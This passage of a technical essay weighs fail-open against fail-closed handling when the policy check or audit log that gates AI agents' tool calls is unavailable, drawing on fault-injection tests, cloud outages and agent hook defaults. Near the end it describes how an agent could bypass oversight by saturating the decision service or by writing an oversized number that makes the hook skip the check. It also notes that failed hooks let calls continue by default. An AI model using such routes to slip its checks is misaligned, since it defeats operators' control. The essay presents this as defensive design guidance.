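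The runtime can also prevent most of the queue. AWS recommends an automatic cutoff that blocks calls to a failing tool, for example after five timeouts in a row, and tests the tool again after 30 seconds. With a 30-second time limit and two requests a second, the fifth timeout arrives after 32 seconds, when about 65 requests have gone out. The other 1,135 or so never leave the runtime, so they have not been carried out, and the runtime can send them gradually once the service recovers. The tests should use a harmless read, since a refund sent as a test could become another held action. Even if lookup settled none of the 65, resolving them would take about 16 staff hours, instead of 300 for the full queue.

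## When the policy check or the audit log is unavailable

Sometimes the agent's request is clear, but the service that must approve or record the action is down. If the runtime refuses the action, no one has to find out later whether it took effect, but work stops. These stoppages become more frequent as each decision depends on more services.

### From request to recorded answer

Shaw measured what a complete record requires and costs, using Oathpost, a product that decides whether agents' tool calls may run. Before an agent issues a $200 refund, a client library in the agent's program sends the details to Oathpost's decision service, which then works through seven steps:

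1. It checks that its policy version matches the one in a separate policy engine.
2. It reads counters, such as the number of recent calls, from a cache.
3. It looks up the tool in a database.
4. It evaluates the policy twice, with the separate engine and with its own code, and continues only if the two agree.
5. It checks budgets, human approvals and the switches that let staff stop an agent.
6. It writes the decision to the database and waits until the record is on disk.
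7. It sends the answer.

If a step fails, the service normally returns a 503 error and no decision. The client library waits up to two seconds for an answer. It retries up to twice if it couldn't connect or received a server error, but not after a timeout, because the service may already have recorded a decision. If it still has no decision, it applies the role's fail mode, which is either "closed" or "open_with_alert".

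The system has to write the record of a decision to disk before it releases the decision. Beshane (2026) explains in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a system that releases the decision first can crash before writing the record, so it can't guarantee that the record survives.

Oathpost links its records in a hash chain. Each record includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. If somebody changes or removes a record in the middle, the later hashes no longer match. But if the newest records disappear, the remaining chain is still valid, so a log can pass every check for tampering even when the approval for the refund is missing.

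### Seventy runs with deliberate faults

Shaw's test client kept its own list of the answers it received, and after each run a checking program compared that list with the chain to find missing records. The client sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. In most runs, a fault began 20 seconds into the run and ended at 40 seconds. The 13 types of fault included crashing, freezing or slowing the database, cutting its network connection, filling its storage, and stopping the policy engine, the cache or the decision service. There were five runs for each type of fault and five with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

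The client received 125,112 decisions. The chain recorded each one exactly once, with the same outcome, and every record matched a request.

Shaw then configured the database to confirm writes before they were on disk, and crashed it in five more runs. Seven decisions the client had already received were missing afterwards, at least one in each run. All had arrived between 2 milliseconds before the crash command and 75 milliseconds after it. The hash chain still verified in all five runs. With the normal setting, the same crash lost nothing. The five runs show that the checking program could detect a missing record, so its clean results in the main test are evidence that no records were lost there.

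The evidence is still limited. A loss would most likely occur within a fraction of a second of a crash, so the number of crashes matters more than the number of decisions, and most faults occurred only five times. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, did not test power cuts, and wrote both the product and the checking program.

The price of the complete record was refused work. Each row of this table covers five runs and 11,139 requests.

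| Fault | Decisions | Refusals (503) | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 |
| Database crashes | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 |
| Database slows by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 |
| Storage for the log fills up | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 |
| Decision service crashes three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 |
| Policy engine crashes | 8,304 | 2,835 | 0 |
| Cache crashes | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 |

When the database or the policy engine crashed, the service refused nearly every request until the component came back. Slowing the database by 50 milliseconds was almost as bad as a crash, with only about one decision a second reaching the client while 30 requests a second arrived. Full storage caused fewer refusals because the last 512 kilobytes took a few seconds to fill. When the cache failed, the service refused requests from the fail-closed role but kept deciding requests from a role whose policy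 only observes. It treated that role's counters as zero and marked the affected rules as "not evaluated".

Service typically returned within a second of the repair, and within five seconds in the slowest runs. The number of refusals therefore depends almost entirely on how long the fault lasts. An operator can reduce refusals by repairing faults faster, without changing the rule.

### A recorded approval is not a recorded refund

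Some approvals in Shaw's log never reached the client in time, because the service writes the record before it delivers the answer. Between those steps, the service can crash, the connection can break, or the client can reach its two-second limit. In one case, the database saved an approval just before crashing, so the service never received the confirmation and returned a 503 error. Even when an approval arrives promptly, the runtime can crash before it calls the payment service.

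Shaw also made 17,810 calls through the real client library during crashes of the database, the decision service and the cache. No call from the fail-closed role ran without a recorded approval. But when the cache crashed, 65 calls from the fail-open role left both a decision in the chain and a local note that the call had run without a decision, because the service answered after the client had stopped waiting. An auditor who adds up the two lists would count these calls twice.

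The client could send its deadline with each request, so that the service refuses the request once the deadline has passed. The client could also link its local note to the decision it stopped waiting for. Shaw proposes both changes but has tested neither. An auditor who wants to know whether the customer got $200 still needs the runtime's record of the call and the payment company's ledger.

### The price in speed

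At 20 requests a second, the decision service spent an average of 28.6 milliseconds on each decision, including 12.9 milliseconds (45%) on writing the record. The limit on decisions per second is more serious than this delay. Across five repetitions, one customer's agents could together get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while 99% of answers arrived within 500 milliseconds. If 300 agents each made a call every six seconds, they would need 50 decisions a second, which is uncomfortably close to the limit.

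Each customer's records form a chain in which every record needs the hash of the one before it, so the service has to write them one at a time. Each write locks the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which limits it to about 77 records a second, however many programs are writing. Customers have separate chains, so four customers' decision services together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer's service.

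Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Four exchanges with the database took an estimated 4.5, and preparing and hashing the record probably took most of the rest. The unsafe setting that lost seven decisions therefore raised the median limit only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, well within the variation between repetitions. Moving the database to another building could lower the limit more than waiting for the disk does. Shaw estimates that 3 extra milliseconds per exchange would roughly halve it.

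Beshane's prototype writes to local files, and waiting for the disk slowed it most. It handled about 242 requests a second when it waited for the disk after each record, and 27,193 when it didn't. A designer should therefore measure what slows the system before giving up any protection for speed. The tests in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* showed that protecting the action itself slows the runtime further.

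### The price in availability

Suppose a refund needs a decision service, a policy engine and a log database. Each is available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. The refund can go ahead only when all three work:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

The runtime therefore refuses refunds for 0.3% of the year, or about 26 hours, compared with about 9 hours if it needed only one such service. A fail-closed role in Oathpost also needs the cache, which as a fourth service at 99.9% would bring the total to 35 hours.

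AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that this calculation gives only a rough order of magnitude, partly because services often do better than their stated targets. Overlapping failures would also reduce the total hours of refusals, to only 9 if all three services share a data centre and always fail together.

At two writes a second, 26 hours of outages would mean nearly 190,000 refused calls. The runtime can resubmit them once the services return, but some will be pointless by then, such as an order for an item that has sold out.

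*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule of thumb at Google that each critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. With three dependencies at 99.99%, the refusals fall to about 2.6 hours a year. The paper also advises counting a shared dependency only once, so if the policy check and the log use the same database, that database counts as one source of outages.

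### Redundancy

Running two copies of each service reduces refusals if either copy can do the work alone. If the copies fail independently, a pair of 99.9% services is unavailable for one millionth of the time, and three such pairs cause about a minute and a half of refusals a year. But a network fault or a bad update often hits both copies, and Treynor and colleagues point out that even distant copies can share a cause of failure. If a tenth of each service's downtime affects both copies, the refusals total more than two and a half hours a year.

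Redundancy costs money, and it is harder to arrange for a log than for a policy engine. Two policy engines can run separately as long as they have the same policy, but two copies of a hash-chained log must keep the records in the same order.

A badly connected second log can make refusals more frequent. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys for other programs, answers a request only if at least one of its logs can record it. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, a second log helps if the first returns an error, but if a write to either log never finishes, Vault's requests hang even though the other log works. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network outage as a possible cause. A user reported a similar problem on the company's forum, in *Vault become slow/unresponsive when one of 2 audit devices is getting slow*. One log was a local file with plenty of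 space, and the other was a network connection to a security monitoring system that had begun to time out. A runtime with two logs therefore needs to limit how long it waits for each write, and rely on the other log when that time runs out.

### Batching

The service can also collect several decisions, write them to disk together and then send all the answers. Each record is still saved before its answer goes out. Each answer takes a little longer, and if the write fails, the service has to refuse the whole batch.

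Saving several records with each disk write helps most when the disk is the bottleneck. Beshane's prototype completes about 242 disk writes a second, so saving ten records with each write could allow more than 2,000 decisions a second. In Oathpost, the service would have to release the lock on the chain before the shared write, and the gain would be small, because removing the wait for the disk entirely only raised the chain's rate from 77 to 96 records a second. Combining the four database exchanges into one could save roughly another 3 milliseconds per record. Shaw suggests both changes but did not test them.

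Another kind of batching acknowledges decisions before they reach the disk, so it no longer guarantees that an acknowledged decision has been saved. Beshane's prototype allows this, but its signed receipt shows whether the record is on disk. A runtime could accept a receipt for a record not yet on disk for a product search, but require the record to be on disk for a refund.

### A cached policy with an expiry

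If the runtime keeps a copy of the last valid policy, it can apply that copy while the decision service is down. Treynor and colleagues describe a system that uses cached data until the data is too old, then fails closed.

The expiry limits how long the runtime can apply an outdated rule. Suppose the cached policy allows refunds up to $300 and expires an hour after it was last refreshed. The decision service fails at 12:00, just after a refresh, and at 12:10 a manager lowers the limit to $100. The runtime can still approve $200 refunds until 13:00. A longer expiry prevents more refusals but leaves the old limit in force for longer. Suppose the year's 26 hours of outages consist of twenty half-hour failures and four that last four hours each. If the cached policy is fresh when each outage begins, a one-hour expiry reduces the time during which the runtime refuses requests to 12 hours, and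 a four-hour expiry reduces it to zero.

Microsoft uses this approach for signing in to business applications. Its *Backup authentication system* describes a service that takes over during an outage, but only for people who have used the same application on the same device within the last three days. The service can't check some conditions live, such as whether somebody still holds a role, so by default it relies on the earlier evaluation. It still blocks people whose access the company has revoked since their last sign-in, for instance after a password change.

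Administrators can turn off the use of old data for individual policies. Microsoft's *Resilience defaults* explains that the backup service then denies access whenever it can't check a condition. A policy that applies only to administrators therefore locks out other employees too, because the service can't tell who is an administrator. Microsoft recommends leaving the setting on, although a person who became an administrator after the session started may then avoid the extra identity check that administrators need.

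An agent product can also apply some cached settings during an outage and withhold others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetches a company's rules at startup and hourly after that. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the agent keeps applying the cached rules if the network fails. But it withholds cached network addresses and credentials until the server confirms them, because they could redirect the request that fetches the current rules. A company can require a fresh copy at every start, but then nobody can start the program while Anthropic's server is unreachable.

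Some parts of a decision don't cache well. Enforcing a limit of ten refunds a day requires today's count, and one machine has no record of what the others have approved. During an outage, the runtime can use a small fixed allowance, as cash machines do. An order to stop an agent should reach the runtime by a separate route, since a cached policy would not include it.

A cached policy does not help when the audit log is unavailable, so the runtime needs somewhere else to record its decisions. It can save them to a local file and send them to the main log later. On Shaw's laptop, safely saving one line to a local file took 0.09 milliseconds. Until the records are sent, they are not part of the shared chain, and they are lost if the machine's disk fails.

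### A fail mode for each kind of tool

A refund and a product search don't need the same protection. Oathpost sets the fail mode by role, so all the tools an agent uses under one role share it. Shaw mentions another system, Tracekit, that sets it for each class of tool. A shop could divide its tools like this:

| Kind of tool | If no decision arrives |
|---|---|
| Searching public product information | Run, with a local record |
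| Reading customer data | Follow the cached policy until it expires, then refuse |
| Refunds, emails and deployments | Refuse |
| Paging an engineer or suspending an agent | Run under a permission granted in advance |

In AWS's terms, the policy check is then a hard dependency for refunds, which can't run without it, and a soft dependency for product searches, which can. The 26 hours of outages remain, but they stop only some of the agents' work. In exchange, somebody has to classify every tool and keep the list up to date, and a refund tool in the wrong class would run unchecked during an outage.

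An agent can also cause the policy check to return no decision. Oathpost's decision service accepts 64 requests at a time and refuses any beyond that with a 503 error, which the client can't distinguish from an outage. An agent that makes enough simultaneous calls could therefore push some of them onto the fail-open path.

A single unusual argument can also keep the policy check from running. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) sent the same test cases to Oathpost by four routes. One route was a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. If an argument contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more, this program failed to convert it and never consulted the decision service. In one example, the policy limited a search to 100 results, so the service would have denied the call. In a fail-closed session, the program refused the call but left no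 decision record. In a fail-open session, it did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing records.

An attacker who can influence what an agent reads might get the agent to write such a number. The runtime should therefore apply the fail-open setting only when it has separate evidence of an outage, such as a failed health check. If the decision service is working but the runtime can't convert a call into a form the service accepts, the runtime should refuse that call, whatever the tool's class.

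## Why operators choose to fail open

When the policy check can't assess a refund call, refusing it is safer, yet many operators let it through. A refused refund causes an error message, a waiting customer and a complaint to the team that runs the check. But a refund that went out unchecked, or twice, looks like any other successful refund, and people may not find it in the accounts until months later, if at all.

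In Shaw's tests of Oathpost's client library, failing closed raised errors that failing open did not. When the database crashed, the library refused 199 of 2,183 calls from a role set to "closed" and let 62 of 1,888 calls from a role set to "open_with_alert" run without a decision. Every call from the closed role went ahead in runs without a fault, so the refusals stopped legitimate work. Each refusal raised an error in the agent's program, while each unchecked call left only a note in a local file. A manager who counts errors would see 199 problems with the closed role and none with the open one.

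### Three cloud outages in 2025

On 12 June 2025, a crash in Service Control took down much of Google Cloud. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the caller's quota. Ventrata, a company whose online checkout had trouble that day, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for new quota checks. The code could not handle blank fields, but it never ran during the gradual rollout because no policy used it yet. According to Google's first statement in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, an automated update then distributed an invalid quota policy worldwide. The policy contained blank fields, which made Service Control crash, restart and crash again in every region.

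Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the failing part of the check everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered within two hours. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they read from.

Google therefore ended the outage by letting requests through without the new check. It also plans to rebuild Service Control to "fail open" when a check fails, but does not specify in its report which checks this covers. A quota check that fails open lets some customers exceed their allowance for an hour, whereas an authorisation check that fails open could let strangers read customers' data.

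Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for many websites. One of its modules scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file of features that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions more than doubled the number of rows in that file (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The module could handle at most 200 features and crashed when it received more. The proxy around it then returned error pages instead of passing traffic on without a score.

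Errors began at 11:20 UTC. The database produced good and bad files in turn, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack. Engineers restored an older file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, though some services did not recover until 17:06.

An older version of the proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots then blocked many real visitors, while sites that did not use it were unaffected. When a system substitutes a default value for a failed check, whether it fails open or closed therefore depends on what the next program does with that value.

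The third outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was adjusting its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool that interfered with the change. They had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule, and doing so exposed an old bug. For 25 minutes, sites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Users could not reach the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase or Anthropic's Claude.ai, according to TechInformed.

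| Outage | Duration | What ended it | Promised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June | Up to 2 h 40 min in the worst region | Switching off the failing check | Checks that fail open |
| Cloudflare, November | About 3 h for most traffic, nearly 6 h in all | Restoring an older file | Let traffic pass with a default classification |
| Cloudflare, December | 25 min | Reverting the change | Use a known-good state or pass traffic unscored |

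Only Google ended its outage by letting requests through unchecked. Cloudflare restored an earlier file or setting, then decided that its systems should have let traffic through in the first place. When it finished changing them in 2026, the rule was more cautious than its original promise. Its systems first fall back on the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, they fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service.

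### Browsers and revoked certificates

A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. If a thief copies the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but browsers need a way to learn that it was revoked. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check the certificate's status with the authority while opening the page. Browsers that used OCSP normally accepted the certificate if no answer came. Firefox has a setting to require an answer, but it is off by default.

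Browser makers had good reasons to fail open. A certificate authority's server may be down, and a hotel's Wi-Fi may block outside queries until the guest has logged in. If browsers required an answer, an outage at one authority could make every site that used it unreachable.

However, a thief with a stolen key has to divert the visitor's traffic to use it, and anyone who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too. The check therefore fails open during the attack it is meant to stop. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, and Chrome stopped making most of these queries.

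Chrome and Firefox download compact lists of revoked certificates in advance rather than failing closed. They can then check a certificate without contacting anyone while the page loads. Industry rules also cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 in 2029, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. A runtime can copy both methods by keeping a local list of suspended agents and giving agents short-lived permissions.

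### Admission webhooks in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software on clusters of machines, lets the operator choose whether to fail open or closed. Before it stores a change, such as an instruction to start a new program, it can send the change to an admission webhook, a separate service that accepts or rejects it. If the webhook returns an error or doesn't respond in time (ten seconds by default), the failurePolicy setting determines whether Kubernetes rejects the change ("Fail") or lets it through ("Ignore"). The beta version of this interface defaulted to Ignore, while the stable version, released in 2019, defaults to Fail.

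Failing closed can leave a cluster unable to repair itself. Webhooks often run on the cluster they protect. If every copy of a webhook crashes, Kubernetes needs the webhook's approval to start a new one, so it rejects the replacement until an administrator removes the webhook's configuration. To prevent this, operators usually exempt the webhook's own part of the cluster from the check.

Gatekeeper, a widely used policy tool for Kubernetes, sets its webhook's failure policy to Ignore by default, so Kubernetes lets requests through when the webhook is down. Gatekeeper also scans the cluster regularly, so it can report a forbidden program that started during the outage. This works well because the program is still there when the scan runs, and an administrator can remove it. A later audit can also find an email that an agent sent without a policy check, but an administrator can't undo the sending.

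### Default settings in agent products

Claude Code also lets most calls continue when a check fails. Companies can attach hooks, which are programs or services that the agent runs at fixed points. A PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can block it. A command hook reports its result through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Anthropic's documentation gives these outcomes for a command hook that prints no decision of its own:

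| What the hook does | By default | With onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with code 0 | Call continues | Call continues |
| Ends with code 2 | Call blocked | Call blocked |
| Ends with code 1 or any other | Call continues | Call blocked |
| Cannot start, for example because its path is wrong | Call continues | Call blocked |
| Reaches its time limit | Call continues | Call blocked |

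"Continues" means the call goes on to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may still refuse it or ask the user. But in the last three cases, the hook doesn't protect a company that relies on it. The third is the easiest to get wrong, because programs conventionally return 1 when they fail, so a guard script that crashes usually lets the call continue. The time limit is also long. According to Anthropic's list of settings, the default for this kind of hook is ten minutes.

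An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation already described this default. The "block" option came later and applies only to hooks that run a command or call a web address. A hook that calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol cannot use it, so the agent's call continues if that tool's server is disconnected.

Some hooks fail closed instead. If a company builds its own agent with Anthropic's software kit, a hook function that times out blocks the call. On Windows, some failed hooks also block the call if Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, is missing. If someone later installs Git Bash for an unrelated reason, the same hook starts to fail open. A company that needs a failed hook to block the call every time should therefore set onFailure explicitly.

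In Oathpost, even roles meant to block calls fail open by default. A role can be stricter than its organisation's default but not looser, so an administrator can make every role fail closed by setting that default to "closed". Otherwise, a role left to fail open by mistake is hard to spot. Shaw found that when Oathpost's hook for coding agents failed open, it showed the user the message "observe mode lets it run", even if the role was in enforce mode.

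A company's authorisation check can fail closed even though the log of its decisions fails open. Envoy, a proxy that many companies place in front of their services, refuses a request by default if its external authorisation service fails. Shaw describes a language-model gateway built on Envoy that lets its logging fail open, and the gateway's first audit queue silently lost data in production. Open Policy Agent, the policy engine that Oathpost uses, buffers its decision log in memory and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full.

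Client libraries that automatically resend a timed-out write, which did so much harm in Li's tests, fail open in a different way.

### The case for failing open

Refusing every call during an outage can do more harm than letting them all through. In an invented example, a policy check is down while agents make 1,000 calls. Each refusal costs $2 in delay and staff time. The check would have stopped only one of the calls, which would have lost the company $200. Refusing all the calls therefore costs $2,000, while letting them all through costs $200.

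Suppose the check would have stopped a share q of calls, each of those calls would lose B, and refusing a call costs h. Letting calls through is cheaper when qB is less than h. With the figures above, refusing is worthwhile only if a bad call costs more than $2,000. B is far below that for most reads and for easily reversed writes.

Refusals can also harm people who have no say in the policy. An electrically locked exit door normally unlocks when the power fails, because trapping people in a fire is worse than letting a thief in. By contrast, an agent that can't page a doctor or an engineer because an audit database is full protects the audit record at the expense of the people it is supposed to help.

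Strict checks can also obstruct repairs. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that security controls kept the company's own staff from the tools they needed in both of its outages. In November, many customers also could not change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that had failed.

Finally, operators may turn off a check that causes outages. Google's engineers ended their outage by disabling part of the check, which was sensible when much of the company's cloud was down. After two such outages, a team has a strong reason to leave the check off. If the realistic choice is between a check that works 99.7% of the time and no check, the first is clearly better, even if it lets everything through for the remaining 26 hours of the year.

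When a control stops people's work, it also encourages them to bypass it. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services. If a shop's agents refuse all refunds for a day, staff may issue them by hand, with no policy check and no record in the runtime.

### Where the case is weaker

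The calculation assumes that bad calls are as rare during an outage as at other times, but they may be more common. An attacker can cause the outage or wait for one, as with the blocked certificate queries. Cloudflare's December outage happened because its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a known vulnerability. Letting all traffic through the firewall for those 25 minutes would have exposed those customers' sites in the week when attackers were most likely to target them. In the invented example, if the share of bad calls rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, letting all 1,000 calls through costs $20,000, ten times as much as refusing them.

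Operators are also likely to underestimate q and B, because they don't see most of the evidence. Customers complain when they don't get a refund, but rarely when they get two. A year without complaints about unchecked refunds is therefore poor evidence that they did no harm. Once the service is back, a shop could get a better estimate by running the policy on its records of the unchecked calls and counting the refusals.

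The calculation also covers only a missing policy check, where nearly all the calls are legitimate. It doesn't justify retrying a refund request that got no response, which is riskier. Even in the earlier example where few first requests had gone through, each retry cost $6 on average, compared with 20 cents for an unchecked call here.

The cloud outages support failing open only where a mistake is unlikely to do lasting damage. Cloudflare wanted traffic to pass in cases like serving a web page without a bot score, which rarely does such damage. Prince reports that in November, when logins failed on Cloudflare's product for accessing companies' internal applications, users got an error page and never reached the application. That inconvenienced many people, but letting them in without a login would have been much worse, and an agent's refund is more like the login than the web page.

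Both companies also concluded that they had distributed changes too fast. All three outages began with a change that spread worldwide within seconds or minutes, and a gradual rollout could have confined each to a small part of the network. The risk that operators will abandon an unreliable check is therefore mainly a reason to make the check reliable. If that takes time, they can still choose whether each kind of tool fails open or closed.

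### Noticing drift and resisting it

A company can choose sensible settings for each tool and still end up with different ones. Someone might turn off the check during an outage and forget to turn it back on, or move a refund tool to a looser class to clear a backlog. These changes don't cause errors, so the company has to look for them.

The runtime should record every call that ran without a decision, and Shaw advises operators to read the number of these calls for each session. Breaking the count down by tool and cause makes it more useful, because one unchecked refund means a setting is wrong, while fifty unchecked product searches are expected during an outage.

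A count of zero may also mean that the counter isn't working. A team can test this by breaking the check on purpose. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a harmless command while the hook's script is missing. With onFailure set to "block", the agent should refuse. A team could repeat this test after every update to the agent or its machine, which would also catch the change that Git Bash causes on Windows.

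**Expiry dates on overrides.** Krebs on Security also asks whether companies planned to undo their emergency changes or had let them become permanent. The best time to decide this is when the change is made. If an engineer turns off the policy check for refunds at 22:00, the override could end automatically at 06:00 unless a named person renews it and gives a reason. The company should review each renewal because, as at Bad Aibling, a low number of overrides does not make the next one safe.

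Settings can also drift towards failing closed. The failures at Cloudflare came from code that crashed on unexpected input, though nobody had meant it to be strict. The company has since written its engineering standards as rules, and it reports that AI reviewers check all code changes against them and send possible violations to a person. A smaller team can list the intended fail mode for each tool and have a program compare the list with the actual settings every night.

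Staff who face a growing queue of held refunds will be tempted to release them without evidence. A shop can set a limit in advance on the time staff spend reviewing them, such as ten hours a week, which is enough for 40 cases at 15 minutes each. If the queue exceeds that limit, the shop keeps the rule and works on the cause, for example by getting a better status query from the payment company. If the time per case falls from 15 minutes to two and the screen shows no better evidence than before, staff are probably approving cases without investigating them.

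Emergency procedures tend to fail in situations where nobody has tried them. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked on other types of rule but failed on one it had not been used on before. Google had a switch ready to turn off its new check, but restarting the service overloaded a database. Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 important services and, after smaller exercises, held a drill on 7 April 2026 in which more than 200 staff practised using backup access.

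A team that runs agents can do the same on a small scale by switching off the policy check during a quiet hour. Searches should continue, refunds should stop, and pages to the on-call engineer should still go through. The team should then restore the check while the agents are retrying the refused calls, and end the drill only when every temporary override has expired and no refund has gone through unchecked.
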